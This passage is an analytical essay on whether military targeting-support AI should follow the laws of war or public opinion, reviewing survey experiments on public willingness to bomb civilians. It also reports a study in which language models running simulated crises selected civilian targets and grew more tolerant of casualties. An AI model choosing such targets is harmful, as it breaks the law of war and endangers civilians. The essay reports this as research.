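# When Public Opinion and the Laws of War Disagree: Which Should Military AI Follow?

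## The rules on killing in war, and the software that now advises on it

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of binding international rules on how armies may use force in armed conflict. It lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers and accepts that attacks on military targets will kill some civilians, but it forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. A government therefore may not bomb a city to shock the enemy into surrender by killing its inhabitants, however many of its own soldiers would die if it continued a ground campaign instead. Yet majorities of Americans approved a strike of this kind in a 2017 survey experiment about an imagined war with Iran, conducted by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino.

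That disagreement now matters for software design. Armed forces have begun to use AI systems that find possible targets, rank them and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. A person still formally decides, but the system's suggestions depend on some standard of acceptable killing, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. That standard could come from the law, military professional ethics or public opinion.

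### The three rules of attack

*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the rules most fully in writing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians as such. Article 48 obliges the parties to tell the two apart at all times, and under Article 51 civilians "shall not be the object of attack". A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which in most cases means taking up arms. For buildings and other objects, Article 52 sets a test with two parts. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The Protocol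 also settles what to do in doubt. A person of uncertain status counts as a civilian, and an attacker must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is serving its normal purpose. (Those presumptions matter a great deal for software that deals in probabilities.)

Proportionality protects civilians who are not the target of an attack. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly. The treaty gives no figure or formula for weighing the two, and "excessive" is vague. Collateral deaths are those an attacker foresees but does not intend when attacking a military target. As Queguiner explains, they are lawful if they are not excessive under this test.

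The duty of precautions, in Article 57, applies even to attacks that would pass the proportionality test. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* acknowledges that what is "feasible" in a given case remains controversial, since the urgency of destroying a target can affect the answer.

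Distinction, proportionality and precautions are separate rules, as the example of an ammunition depot on the edge of a town shows. If the attacker bombs the houses across the road to frighten the depot's workers away, the attack breaks distinction. If the attacker bombs the depot itself, knowing that it holds only a few crates and that the blast will bring down an occupied apartment block, the attack breaks proportionality. If the depot is full and important, a few deaths next door would not be excessive. But the attacker still fails to take precautions by striking at noon if a strike at night, when the street was empty, would have worked just as well.

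Proportionality cannot justify the bombing of the city, however many soldiers' lives are at stake, because proportionality applies only to harm that is incidental to an attack on a military target, and here the civilians are the target. A government also cannot justify the bombing on the grounds that the enemy did it first, because Article 51 bars reprisals against civilians, and one side's violations do not release the other from its duties.

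By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the wiki article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. The same rules still bind both countries as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and their acceptance of that practice as law, and which binds every state, whatever treaties it has ratified. Henckaerts (2005), summarising a large ICRC study of that practice, lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary in both wars between states and civil wars. The one partial exception is the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets, which is only "arguably" customary in civil wars. The customary rules for civil wars also bind armed groups.

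The ICRC campaigns for this law as well as recording it, so its word alone might not settle the matter. But *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022), which analysed citations by states, courts and other bodies, found that they increasingly treat the study as highly authoritative. France voted against Article 51 at the drafting conference because it feared the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper defence against an invader. Even so, it entered no reservation to that provision when it ratified (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck 2005, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). Frequent violations do not cancel a rule. Governments accused of attacking civilians usually deny the facts or call the deaths unintended, and the ICRC's *Customary international humanitarian law* reasonably treats such excuses as an admission that the prohibition exists. The reach of some rules is still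 unsettled, and Henckaerts himself lists the scope and application of proportionality among the points that need clarification.

### Just war doctrine and the revisionist challenge

The law rests on an older moral tradition, just war doctrine, which asks when it is right to go to war and how it is right to fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives six traditional conditions for going to war: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. The list for conduct in war is shorter and much like the law: soldiers must intentionally attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate, and use the least harmful means that will work. On the traditional view, neither list depends on the other, so soldiers can fight a just war by criminal means or an unjust war strictly by the rules. Michael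 Walzer, the American philosopher who gave this view its best-known modern statement, called the two "logically independent", in a passage that *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2004) quotes and argues against.

Several moral principles closely match the legal rules. Noncombatant immunity, which forbids soldiers to attack civilians deliberately, underlies the legal rule of distinction. Due care resembles the rule of precautions but is stricter. It holds that soldiers should accept some extra risk to spare civilians, whereas Article 57 requires what is feasible and does not specify how much danger a soldier must bear. The moral equality of soldiers holds that the same rules apply to both sides, aggressor and defender. The Protocol's preamble likewise rules out applying its rules differently based on the causes for which the parties fight.

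Doctrine and law resemble each other partly because Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* and the Protocol, both from 1977, responded to Vietnam and the anticolonial wars. Lazar argues in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017) that modern philosophers of war owe more to these legal texts than to earlier theologians. Doctrine and law still differ in places. Walzer allowed deliberate attacks on civilians in a "supreme emergency", a catastrophe on the scale of a Nazi victory in Europe, whereas the Protocol bans them "in all circumstances".

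Walzer based his account on individual rights. Everyone has a right to life, and an act of war is legitimate only if it does not violate the rights of the people it targets, so each target must have lost or surrendered that right by something he did. Walzer argued that soldiers on either side have done so simply by fighting, because they threaten other people and have allowed themselves to become dangerous by serving in an army. Everyone else keeps the right. Noncombatant immunity and the equality of soldiers both follow from this one argument, which is a large part of its appeal. Proportionality needs separate support, and Walzer's is closer to a compromise. No army can fight without killing some bystanders, so anyone who rejects pacifism has to permit some of those deaths.

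Revisionist just war theory holds that the same moral principles govern killing in war and in ordinary life. On this view, a person is liable to attack, meaning that killing him does not wrong him, if he is responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not he wears a uniform. Jeff McMahan is the leading revisionist, and Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe are prominent among the others. Some writers call their position reductive individualism.

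Their simplest objection is that two of Walzer's principles conflict. Under the first, civilian deaths must be proportionate to the worth of the military objective; under the second, soldiers on both sides are morally equal. But if the objective is itself wrong, as when Iraq set out to capture Kuwait's territory and oil in 1990, it has no worth to weigh against the deaths of bystanders, so even one such death is disproportionate. Since practically every war kills some innocent people, soldiers on the unjust side cannot fight permissibly, and the two sides are not morally equal. Lazar, who otherwise defends broadly traditional conclusions, thinks this is the most telling objection of all, and it is hard to answer if the question is what morality asks of an individual soldier.

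The revisionists also reject Walzer's account of how people lose their rights. Allied soldiers landing in Normandy threatened the lives of the Germans defending the beaches, but it would be strange to conclude that this gave the Germans a right to kill them. So posing a threat is not enough to make someone liable to be killed. It does not seem necessary either, since a president who orders a drone strike is responsible for it without firing anything. *The Morality and Law of War* summarizes these critics' criterion for liability as responsibility for contributing to a threat of unjustified harm.

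Civilians contribute to wars too, so if contributing to an unjust war makes a person liable to attack, many civilians may be liable. As much as a quarter of the population in a modern industrial country works in war-related industries, and most of the rest pay taxes or vote. Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014) accepts much of this conclusion, arguing that noncombatants who intentionally contribute to an unjust war forfeit their protection and become liable to attack by the just side. According to Justice Everywhere's *Causal Contribution in War*, McMahan and Fabre disagree because they think most civilians' contributions are too small or too remote to make them liable.

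Lazar calls this problem the responsibility dilemma. If liability to be killed requires a high degree of responsibility, civilians are not legitimate targets, but neither are the many soldiers who are conscripted, frightened or ineffective, and an army that may not shoot them can hardly fight. If a low degree is enough, all the soldiers on the unjust side are legitimate targets, but so is a large part of its civilian population. McMahan answers that the soldiers of the unjust side are nearly always more responsible than its civilians. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lazar finds a double standard in that answer, because in McMahan's own theory of self-defence even slight responsibility makes a person liable if the alternative is the death of someone wholly innocent.

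Lazar gives up part of Walzer's theory to save the rest. He concedes that many soldiers have done nothing to forfeit their lives, but argues that killing an innocent civilian is still worse than killing an innocent soldier, because soldiers can better avoid harm and place themselves between the enemy and their own civilians to draw fire. On this view, ordinary military aims may sometimes justify killing innocent soldiers, but only an extreme emergency could justify killing innocent civilians.

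A revisionist would still find the bombing of a city unacceptable, because a city is full of children and no theory of liability makes them legitimate targets. In practice, revisionism and the law differ over smaller choices. Suppose one attack on an aggressor's forces would endanger workers in an arms factory and another would endanger the same number of farmers. The law treats both groups as civilians and gives their lives equal weight. A consistent revisionist would rather put the arms workers at risk, but only if the attacker's own war is just. Dill and Schubiger designed the survey in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021) around this kind of divergence, because it lets a researcher tell a legal preference from a moral one.

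Most revisionists do not want to rewrite the law, mainly for pragmatic reasons. For example, nearly every army believes its cause is just, so a rule that gave extra licence to the just side would give it to everyone. Drawing on American public opinion, Sagan and Valentino (2019) warn in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* that putting revisionist principles into the law would reinforce intuitions that encourage the killing of civilians. Most revisionists do think, though, that an individual caught between law and morality should follow conscience. This advice makes sense for a soldier who can refuse an order, but it is much less clear what it means for a program that many officers share and that somebody had to configure in advance.

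### What the software does, and what aligning it means

A targeting-support system is software that helps people find, rank or assess targets, or estimate the harm of an attack, while a human formally decides. Its work falls into stages, though a given product may cover only some of them. In the depot example, the software first scans more images and reports than any staff could read in full and detects something, such as unusual traffic around a warehouse. It then compares the site with other information and labels it a probable ammunition store. Next, it ranks the site against other candidates by some measure of military value or urgency. It then estimates the harm an attack would do to people living nearby. Finally, it recommends striking, striking later, gathering more information, or leaving the site alone.

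The later stages matter more morally. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of American military AI, separates systems that collect and display battlefield data from those that suggest courses of action. Drinkall writes that the second kind reshape "the decision space". He puts Maven, the American targeting system that Palantir supplies, in the second group. That group also includes Thunderforge, a planning project built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Pentagon intends Thunderforge to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames.

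Once launched, an autonomous weapon searches for targets and determines when to strike, perhaps with no chance for a human to intervene. A targeting-support system does not fire. The two are less distinct than their definitions suggest, however, because the same language model can serve as an adviser that answers questions, a planner that proposes actions it cannot carry out, or an agent with authority to act. These uses differ mostly in the permission people grant. Even when a human makes the decision, it can become a formality. Drinkall counts the erosion of meaningful deliberation among the main risks of such systems, and an officer with little time and a short list of options may never consider one that the software left out.

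Aligning a system to a standard means designing, training and testing it so that its recommendations satisfy that standard. The alignment standard is the norm its makers and users apply to judge a recommendation good or bad. A perfectly accurate system, one that identified every depot correctly and predicted civilian deaths exactly, could still recommend the wrong strikes, because facts alone don't determine how many deaths a depot is worth. A system has a standard even when nobody states it, because somebody still decides what confidence level the software must reach before it labels a building military, and whose deaths to include in the estimate.

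Drinkall's own experiment suggests what happens when nobody has chosen a standard with war in mind. He had three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, direct imaginary nations through 90 simulated crises. He judges "alignment" by whether a model avoids the worst violations, not by how it reasons internally. All three models selected civilian objects as targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, and tolerance for civilian casualties rose as the crises went on. Newer models have since overtaken these off-the-shelf ones, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. His inference still holds despite those limits. If models differ this much, a military that picks one is also picking a level of legal and moral risk.

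Just war doctrine, traditional or revisionist, supplies arguments about what the standard should be, but the serious candidates are standards that some institution or public already holds. Under legal doctrine, the system would have to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, so it could not offer the bombing of the city as an option, however many soldiers that would save. Under professional military ethics, it would follow the standards that armed forces teach and enforce among themselves through codes, training, rules of engagement and civilian-harm policy, which can require more restraint than the law does. Under popular preference, it would recommend what the public chooses or approves when asked about the use of force, and a system that followed the majorities in the Iran experiment would propose the bombing.

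## What people choose when civilian deaths would save soldiers or win a war

In August 1945, 85% of Americans told pollsters they approved of President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015, only 46% thought it had been the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Some scholars took the decline as evidence that Americans now saw nuclear weapons as taboo, or had accepted that armies must not kill civilians on purpose. Sagan and Valentino doubted this because Japan had since become a close ally, and because none of the later polls had asked people to choose, as Truman had to, between bombing a city and sending soldiers to die in an invasion.

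### A city or a ground war

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, moved that choice to the present day. In July 2015, YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news article about a war with Iran. In the story, the United States imposes sanctions after catching Iran violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people (the toll at Pearl Harbor, though respondents weren't told this). American aircraft destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and air force, but Iran refuses to surrender, and an invasion stalls after 10,000 American deaths. The generals then offer the president two options. He can press on to Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into unconditional surrender. The mock article described the bombing as "deliberately killing civilians"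 (quoted in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 2017), so a careful reader would not have mistaken the deaths for collateral damage.

All three groups read about the same ground war, but each read about a different strike. When a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6% preferred the strike to the invasion. When a conventional raid would kill the same number, 67% did. The 11-point gap suggests that Americans dislike nuclear weapons, but this dislike doesn't protect the people of Mashhad, because support for killing them rises when the weapon is conventional. Support for a nuclear strike fell to 47.7% when it would kill 2 million. That shows some restraint, though not much, since an extra 1.9 million deaths reduced support by about 8 points.

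Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike, regardless of their own preference. About 59% said they would approve of a nuclear strike, and the share was practically the same whether it would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. At least one respondent in nine, then, would have approved of killing 2 million people despite not preferring it. Reports of this experiment often confuse approving of the strike with preferring it.

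Every version of the strike violates both the rule of distinction and the moral principle of noncombatant immunity. But people who chose the ground war did not necessarily believe in that principle. Someone who thought 2 million deaths too many, but would have accepted 50,000, would also have chosen the ground war. Sagan and Valentino conclude that the majority's commitment to noncombatant immunity "is shallow" once an enemy has provoked Americans and soldiers' lives are at stake. They repeat this conclusion in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange about the experiment.

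Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that 84% of the strike's supporters held Iran's leaders morally responsible for the civilian deaths because Iran had started the war. Almost 70% also agreed that Iranian civilians bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. This sounds a little like the revisionist idea of liability, but the children of Mashhad had contributed nothing to the war, and an adult's failure to overthrow a dictatorship is a very weak contribution.

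Some of the written explanations were cruder. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, quotes one respondent who wrote "Kill the cockroaches" and another who thought Muslims needed "to be taught a lesson". How common such feelings were is open to dispute. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019) reports that in a later replication, only 12% of the people who preferred to bomb the city gave reasons of this kind.

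Another version of the survey gives better evidence about motive than the comments do. It added a way to end the war without an invasion or a nuclear strike. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would give up political power but stay on as a spiritual leader with immunity from prosecution for war crimes, an arrangement modeled on Truman's assurance about the Japanese emperor. Given this option, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000. So more than a quarter of the strike's original support depended on the lack of a better alternative. Saving soldiers can't fully explain the remaining support, because the deal would have saved them too. Preble sees a hunger for vengeance in this. Some respondents may simply have wanted the regime gone, or expected it to cheat, but the strike would still be a deliberate attack on civilians.

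### Three attacks on an Afghan village

The Iran story combines a nuclear weapon, a hated enemy and a second Pearl Harbor. Sagan and Valentino had already run three simpler experiments in August 2014, each focused on one principle. They published the results in 2018 as *Not Just a War Theory* and also describe the designs in an article for OpenGlobalRights. A large representative sample of Americans read about a Taliban target in an Afghan village and chose between two ways of attacking it.

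In the distinction experiment, the target was a chemical weapons facility. A small air strike had a 45% chance of destroying it and would kill about 20 villagers, while a large one had a 90% chance and would kill 500. Some respondents read that the deaths would be collateral, and others read that American forces would aim at the villagers' homes to "send a strong signal" to other villages not to support the Taliban. Support for the large strike did not fall when the killing was deliberate, and nearly two-thirds of Americans preferred it in that version.

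This is the clearest breach of distinction in the literature, because the odds and the death toll stay the same and only the intention changes. Lawyers could argue over whether destroying a chemical weapons plant justifies 480 more collateral deaths, but attacking the homes is unlawful however valuable the plant is. The respondents seem to have considered the odds and the toll and ignored the aim. Significantly more of them preferred the large strike when the villagers supported the Taliban politically than when they opposed it, although the law gives no weight to a civilian's opinions. A revisionist would also struggle to justify this preference, since sympathising with an armed group is not the same as contributing to its attacks.

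Other experiments suggest that intention can matter to the public. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on civilian deaths, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental and fell as they became more intentional. Roblin attributes this to an automatic revulsion at cruelty to defenseless people, with little reference to the laws of war, and gives the 2004 photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib as an example. Perhaps the village story weakened that reaction by tying the deliberate killing to the destruction of a chemical weapons plant. If so, the public does have a norm against killing civilians deliberately, but it weakens when the killing brings some gain, which is when soldiers most need the norm.

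The due care experiment measured how much danger people thought soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Artillery would destroy a chemical weapons laboratory at no risk to American troops but kill 200 villagers. A house-to-house assault would kill no villagers but would kill American soldiers, from 5 in one version to 50 in another. Just over half of respondents (50.5%) chose the assault when 5 soldiers would die, but nearly three-quarters chose the artillery when 50 would die.

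Sagan and Valentino count this as partial respect for due care, since fewer people wanted the artillery when it saved fewer soldiers. That is fair, but the test is easy to pass, because anyone who gives foreign civilians even a little weight will start to hesitate if the artillery saves few enough soldiers. Half the public still chose to kill 200 villagers to save 5 soldiers. It is harder to say whether the artillery would also be illegal, because the duty of precautions leaves open how much danger soldiers must accept.

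Of the principles tested, proportionality had the most support. Respondents chose between two strikes on a meeting of Taliban leaders, one with a 45% chance of success and 20 civilian deaths, the other with a 90% chance and 200 deaths. In one story the leaders were senior, and killing them would have a major effect on the war. In the other they were "low ranking", and American commanders said killing them would have little effect. Support for the larger strike dropped by over 20% when the leaders were unimportant, so people did weigh civilian deaths against the military value of the target, as the rule requires. Even so, 44% still wanted the larger strike in that case, accepting 180 more deaths for a better chance of killing the leaders. Although "excessive" is a vague standard, it is hard to define it in a way that excludes those deaths.

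### Compatriots and retribution

*Kettles of Hawks*, a 2022 survey experiment by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found similar reasoning in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis gave the most hawkish answers, French and American respondents were about equally hawkish, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. In each country, a majority or near majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons, but support fell as the number of collateral deaths rose. Absolute prohibitions had little influence anywhere. People in all four countries do something like what proportionality demands, but they also weigh factors that the law excludes.

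A preference for compatriots over foreign civilians and a desire for retribution helped explain which people were more hawkish.

In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) examined the preference for compatriots further by asking Americans, Britons and Israelis to choose between protecting their own soldiers and avoiding foreign civilian casualties. Many of the civilians killed by Western forces die as a result of this choice. Planned air operations rarely kill large numbers of civilians, but soldiers under fire call in urgent strikes, which are much more dangerous to people nearby. Israelis were significantly more likely than the others to put their soldiers first. Nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to risk their lives each explained part of the variation among individuals. Israeli respondents were more nationalistic and less inclined to think that their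 soldiers had consented.

It is reasonable to feel that a state owes conscripts more protection than volunteers, who accepted the danger in a way that conscripts did not. But civilians have not consented either, so consent may explain why people worry about conscripts without justifying shifting the danger to civilians. The duty to take precautions to protect civilians is the same for a conscript army as for a volunteer one.

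Concern for soldiers may also explain why women supported the strikes in the Iran surveys at least as much as men did, although women usually favour war less. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, put variants of the Iran story to 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. In all ten of the surveys they compared that gave a number of expected American deaths, more women than men preferred the nuclear strike. In two other versions, continuing the war would bring political tension and public opposition, with no mention of dead soldiers, and men were more hawkish than women. This suggests that the women wanted to protect the troops, though a 2019 survey with the same story found men more approving even when 20,000 soldiers were at risk.

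That earlier survey is the main source on retribution. In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) gave the Iran story to 444 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They also asked about four domestic issues: the death penalty, raids on immigrants, a strict abortion law and gun rights. Of the people who took what the researchers considered the punitive position on all four, 66% approved of the nuclear strike, compared with fewer than 10% of those who took it on none. Respondents who felt distant from Iranians, or rated them as less than fully evolved human beings, were also far more likely to approve. The researchers call this "virtuous violence", a phrase from the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai, who argue that people often commit violence because they think it is morally right.

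The 2024 surveys, which used eight attitudes instead of four, allow a partial check on whether the four questions simply identify Republicans. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000. Among highly punitive respondents, the shares were nearly identical, at 46.9% and 46.7%, so punitiveness seems to matter more than party. However, the two are hard to separate because the eight attitudes include views on Confederate monuments and the southern border, and only 13 Republicans in that half of the sample counted as unpunitive.

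### How little the number of victims matters

In the 2019 survey, half of the respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million. Approval was 34.5% in one group and 33.9% in the other. Slovic and his co-authors attribute this to psychic numbing, their term for feelings not growing in proportion to the number of deaths. In their account, people judge the bombing by how bad the deaths feel, and 2 million deaths do not feel twenty times worse than 100,000.

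Approval was much lower than the roughly 59% that Sagan and Valentino had found four years earlier. The researchers think their answer scale may be partly responsible. They labelled every point as approval or disapproval, whereas the original survey left the middle of the scale unlabelled, and people may hesitate to openly approve of using nuclear weapons against civilians. They also suggest that some Democrats were unwilling to back a strike that Donald Trump would presumably have ordered. The sample was a paid online panel with equal numbers from the two parties, so its overall level of approval is a poor guide to national opinion. The comparison between the two death tolls is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other.

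Each of these people read only one death toll, so their answers don't show that they saw no difference between killing 100,000 and killing 2 million. The 2024 surveys began in the same way but later offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Of the respondents who had started with the smaller strike, 28.2% now chose it and 4.0% chose the larger one, so people can evidently tell the two apart when they see them together.

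However, among respondents who had first read only about the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose once the smaller strike became available. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to comparison, since killing 100,000 people looks moderate beside killing 2 million. One respondent called the smaller bomb "fair". The lower death toll does not make the smaller strike lawful, because both strikes attack civilians as such.

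Respondents paid more attention to the number of American soldiers at risk, which the researchers varied from 100 to 40,000. When the story gave no figure, about one person in seven preferred a nuclear strike. At 100 expected American deaths, more than a fifth did, whichever Iranian death toll they had read. At 40,000, support reached 50% for the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians and 35.9% for the one that would kill 2 million. Support for the two strikes diverged only when expected American deaths reached 8,000. Comments suggest that some respondents saw 100,000 Iranian lives for 40,000 American soldiers' lives as a nearly even exchange, but balked at 2 million.

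People were inconsistent even in how they valued soldiers' lives. Support was lower for a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although each would save 8,000 people. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which each additional loss matters less than the one before.

In the four-country study, support fell as collateral deaths rose. Taken together with that study, these results show that people do respond to the number of victims, but inconsistently, because their response depends on which other figures they are shown. Proportionality requires a more consistent judgement, because a strike that would be excessive on its own does not become acceptable when someone proposes a worse one.

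### Soldiers on the wrong side

In all the Iran surveys, the enemy started the war and the soldiers at risk were American, so it is hard to know whether respondents were favouring their own side or the side with the just cause. Sagan and Valentino separated these motives in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, their 2019 survey on whether soldiers on both sides of a war are moral equals. They used imaginary countries so that patriotism could not affect the answers.

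According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), 750 American adults each read one of five stories about two countries, Eastland and Westria. In one, Eastland invades without provocation, takes two oil fields and kills 500 Westrian soldiers in an assault on a military base. In another, Eastland makes the same assault in response to a Westrian invasion. The soldiers act lawfully in both stories, but 62.8% judged that Eastland's soldiers had acted ethically when they were defending their country, and only 22% when they were the aggressors.

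Under traditional just war doctrine, the two figures should be equal, while revisionists would expect the gap. The public also accepted the revisionist idea that responsibility depends on choice. For ordinary soldiers who had merely taken part in the unjust war, 56.9% favoured prison and 40.6% favoured execution. When the soldiers were unwilling conscripts, support for execution fell to 21.8%. That is still startling support for executing conscripts who fought within the rules. The law would punish none of these soldiers, because it does not make ordinary soldiers criminals for joining in their government's aggression.

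The last two stories added a massacre in which Eastland's soldiers, after capturing the base, execute unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers, and leave the bodies in a ditch. When Eastland was the aggressor, 73.1% of respondents wanted prison for the soldiers and 18.5% wanted no punishment. When Eastland was defending itself, 43% wanted no punishment, and Sagan and Valentino conclude that about half of Americans would overlook the crime. No leading revisionist would agree, since a soldier's child is not responsible for the threat. Many respondents took the revisionist idea that soldiers on the unjust side act wrongly and treated it as permission for the just side to kill civilians. Sagan had expected Americans to be lenient only with their own forces, but found that many would excuse any soldiers whose cause they thought just.

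The massacre figures come from one modest survey, and *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), a published reply to it, urges caution about broad conclusions. *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), another reply, suggests that people might answer differently if they were first asked to consider how they would want an enemy to treat them. Independent experiments support the milder finding that the justice of a war's cause affects how people judge soldiers' conduct. In these experiments, described in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?*, most people endorsed the equality of soldiers as an abstract principle but judged soldiers on the just side more leniently for exactly the same acts.

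### Polls on real strikes

Researchers can fix the facts in an experiment but not in a real war. Slovic and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by basing a scenario on an actual decision. In June 2019 President Trump called off a missile strike on Iran, which had shot down an unmanned American drone, after an adviser told him the strike might kill 150 people. Two months later, the researchers presented 219 Americans with a version in which an American pilot had also died. Only 36.5% favoured the strike, though they did not have to choose between killing civilians and losing an army. The researchers call 150 deaths for one disproportionate. That is a fair description of retaliation, but the legal test of proportionality does not take into account how many people the enemy has already killed.

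Opinion about Hiroshima shows how much the form of a question can change the answer. Preble reports that in a 2015 poll offering several courses of action, 28.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs as Truman did, 31.6% favoured first demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area, and 14.4% would have used no atomic bomb. That same year, 55.6% preferred to destroy Mashhad. The Hiroshima question concerned a friendly country and a war long over, and it included the option of a demonstration, which the Mashhad question did not.

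The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace have tested whether legal arguments affect support for a current policy, drone strikes. As Sagan and Valentino recount on OpenGlobalRights, telling people that the strikes violate international law reduced support by 6% to 8%. Even so, more than 40% approved, almost twice as many as objected.

The American public was unenthusiastic when the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *US public opinion could tie Trump’s hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) cites an Economist/YouGov poll, half of it taken before the attack and half after, in which only about half of Trump's supporters thought the strikes were a good idea. Support was even lower among Democrats, women and younger people. Carpenter, whose replication of the Iran experiment produced much less alarming results than the original, argues that Americans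 would not tolerate large attacks on Iranian cities. Carpenter may be right, but the poll is weak evidence for this claim. The targets were military, so people could oppose the strikes without considering civilians, and 58% of respondents said the danger of a world war had grown. Also, unlike in the experiment, Iran had not attacked the United States first, and Preble had warned in 2017 that support might be much lower for a war that America started.

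In a survey about the war of 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a question closer to the law: whether each country in the conflict was doing enough to avoid civilian casualties, which is roughly what the duty of precautions is about. Pew surveyed 3,507 American adults between March 23 and 29, during the fighting, and Israelis and Palestinians mostly after the ceasefire in early April. Views differed widely. Sagan and Valentino told every respondent how many people would die and what their deaths would gain, but Pew's respondents had to rely on what they had heard and believed about the war. The answer that the United States is doing enough could therefore come from someone who thinks few civilians have died, or from someone who knows that many have and considers the war worth it.

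## Whether these surveys measure settled moral views

Anyone who wanted a targeting system to follow public opinion would have to decide which opinion to use, because a person's answers about the same attack can change with the wording of the question. "Public intuition" can mean the option people pick when a survey offers only two. It can mean a general principle they endorse, such as that armies must never attack civilians. Or it can mean the judgement they reach once they know the facts and the law and have had time to think. The same person might sincerely choose to bomb Mashhad rather than lose 20,000 soldiers, agree that attacking civilians is always wrong, and decide after an evening of argument that the president should negotiate.

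Respondents in the Iran experiment made a forced choice, and from their answers Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans' commitment to the principle of noncombatant immunity is shallow. The less stable those answers are, the weaker that inference is.

### The same story with different questions

Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran story with variations in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), and summarized the main results for a general audience in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. They surveyed 2,500 Americans, again through YouGov, and everyone read the version in which the strike would kill 100,000 civilians.

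One group answered the original question on a six-point scale with no midpoint, which ran from continuing the ground war to striking the city. Of this group, 57% leaned towards the strike. Carpenter and Montgomery describe the attack as saturation bombing, so the closest comparison is the 67% who preferred a conventional raid in 2015.

Another group first rated how strongly they agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians intentionally, and 46% of them supported the strike. A third group, given no scale, wrote down what they would do if they were president, and only 34% said they would strike. Nearly half rejected both options and wanted to withdraw, negotiate, bomb only military targets, or never have entered the war. UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, reports that many were incredulous at the idea of attacking a city and called it un-American.

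Even when support for the strike fell to 34%, it was still more popular than the ground war among people who accepted the terms of the story. Nearly half the group rejected both options, so only about a fifth can have chosen the ground war. The open question showed how many people don't accept those terms. Some of them were avoiding a hard choice, since a president who has already lost 10,000 soldiers cannot decide never to have gone to war. But a president can negotiate or bomb military targets, and a survey that leaves out those options will count some people as supporters of the strike who would abandon it if offered an alternative. Sagan and Valentino's own version with a diplomatic deal supports this, since the 40.3% who still wanted the strike are not far from Carpenter and Montgomery's 34%.

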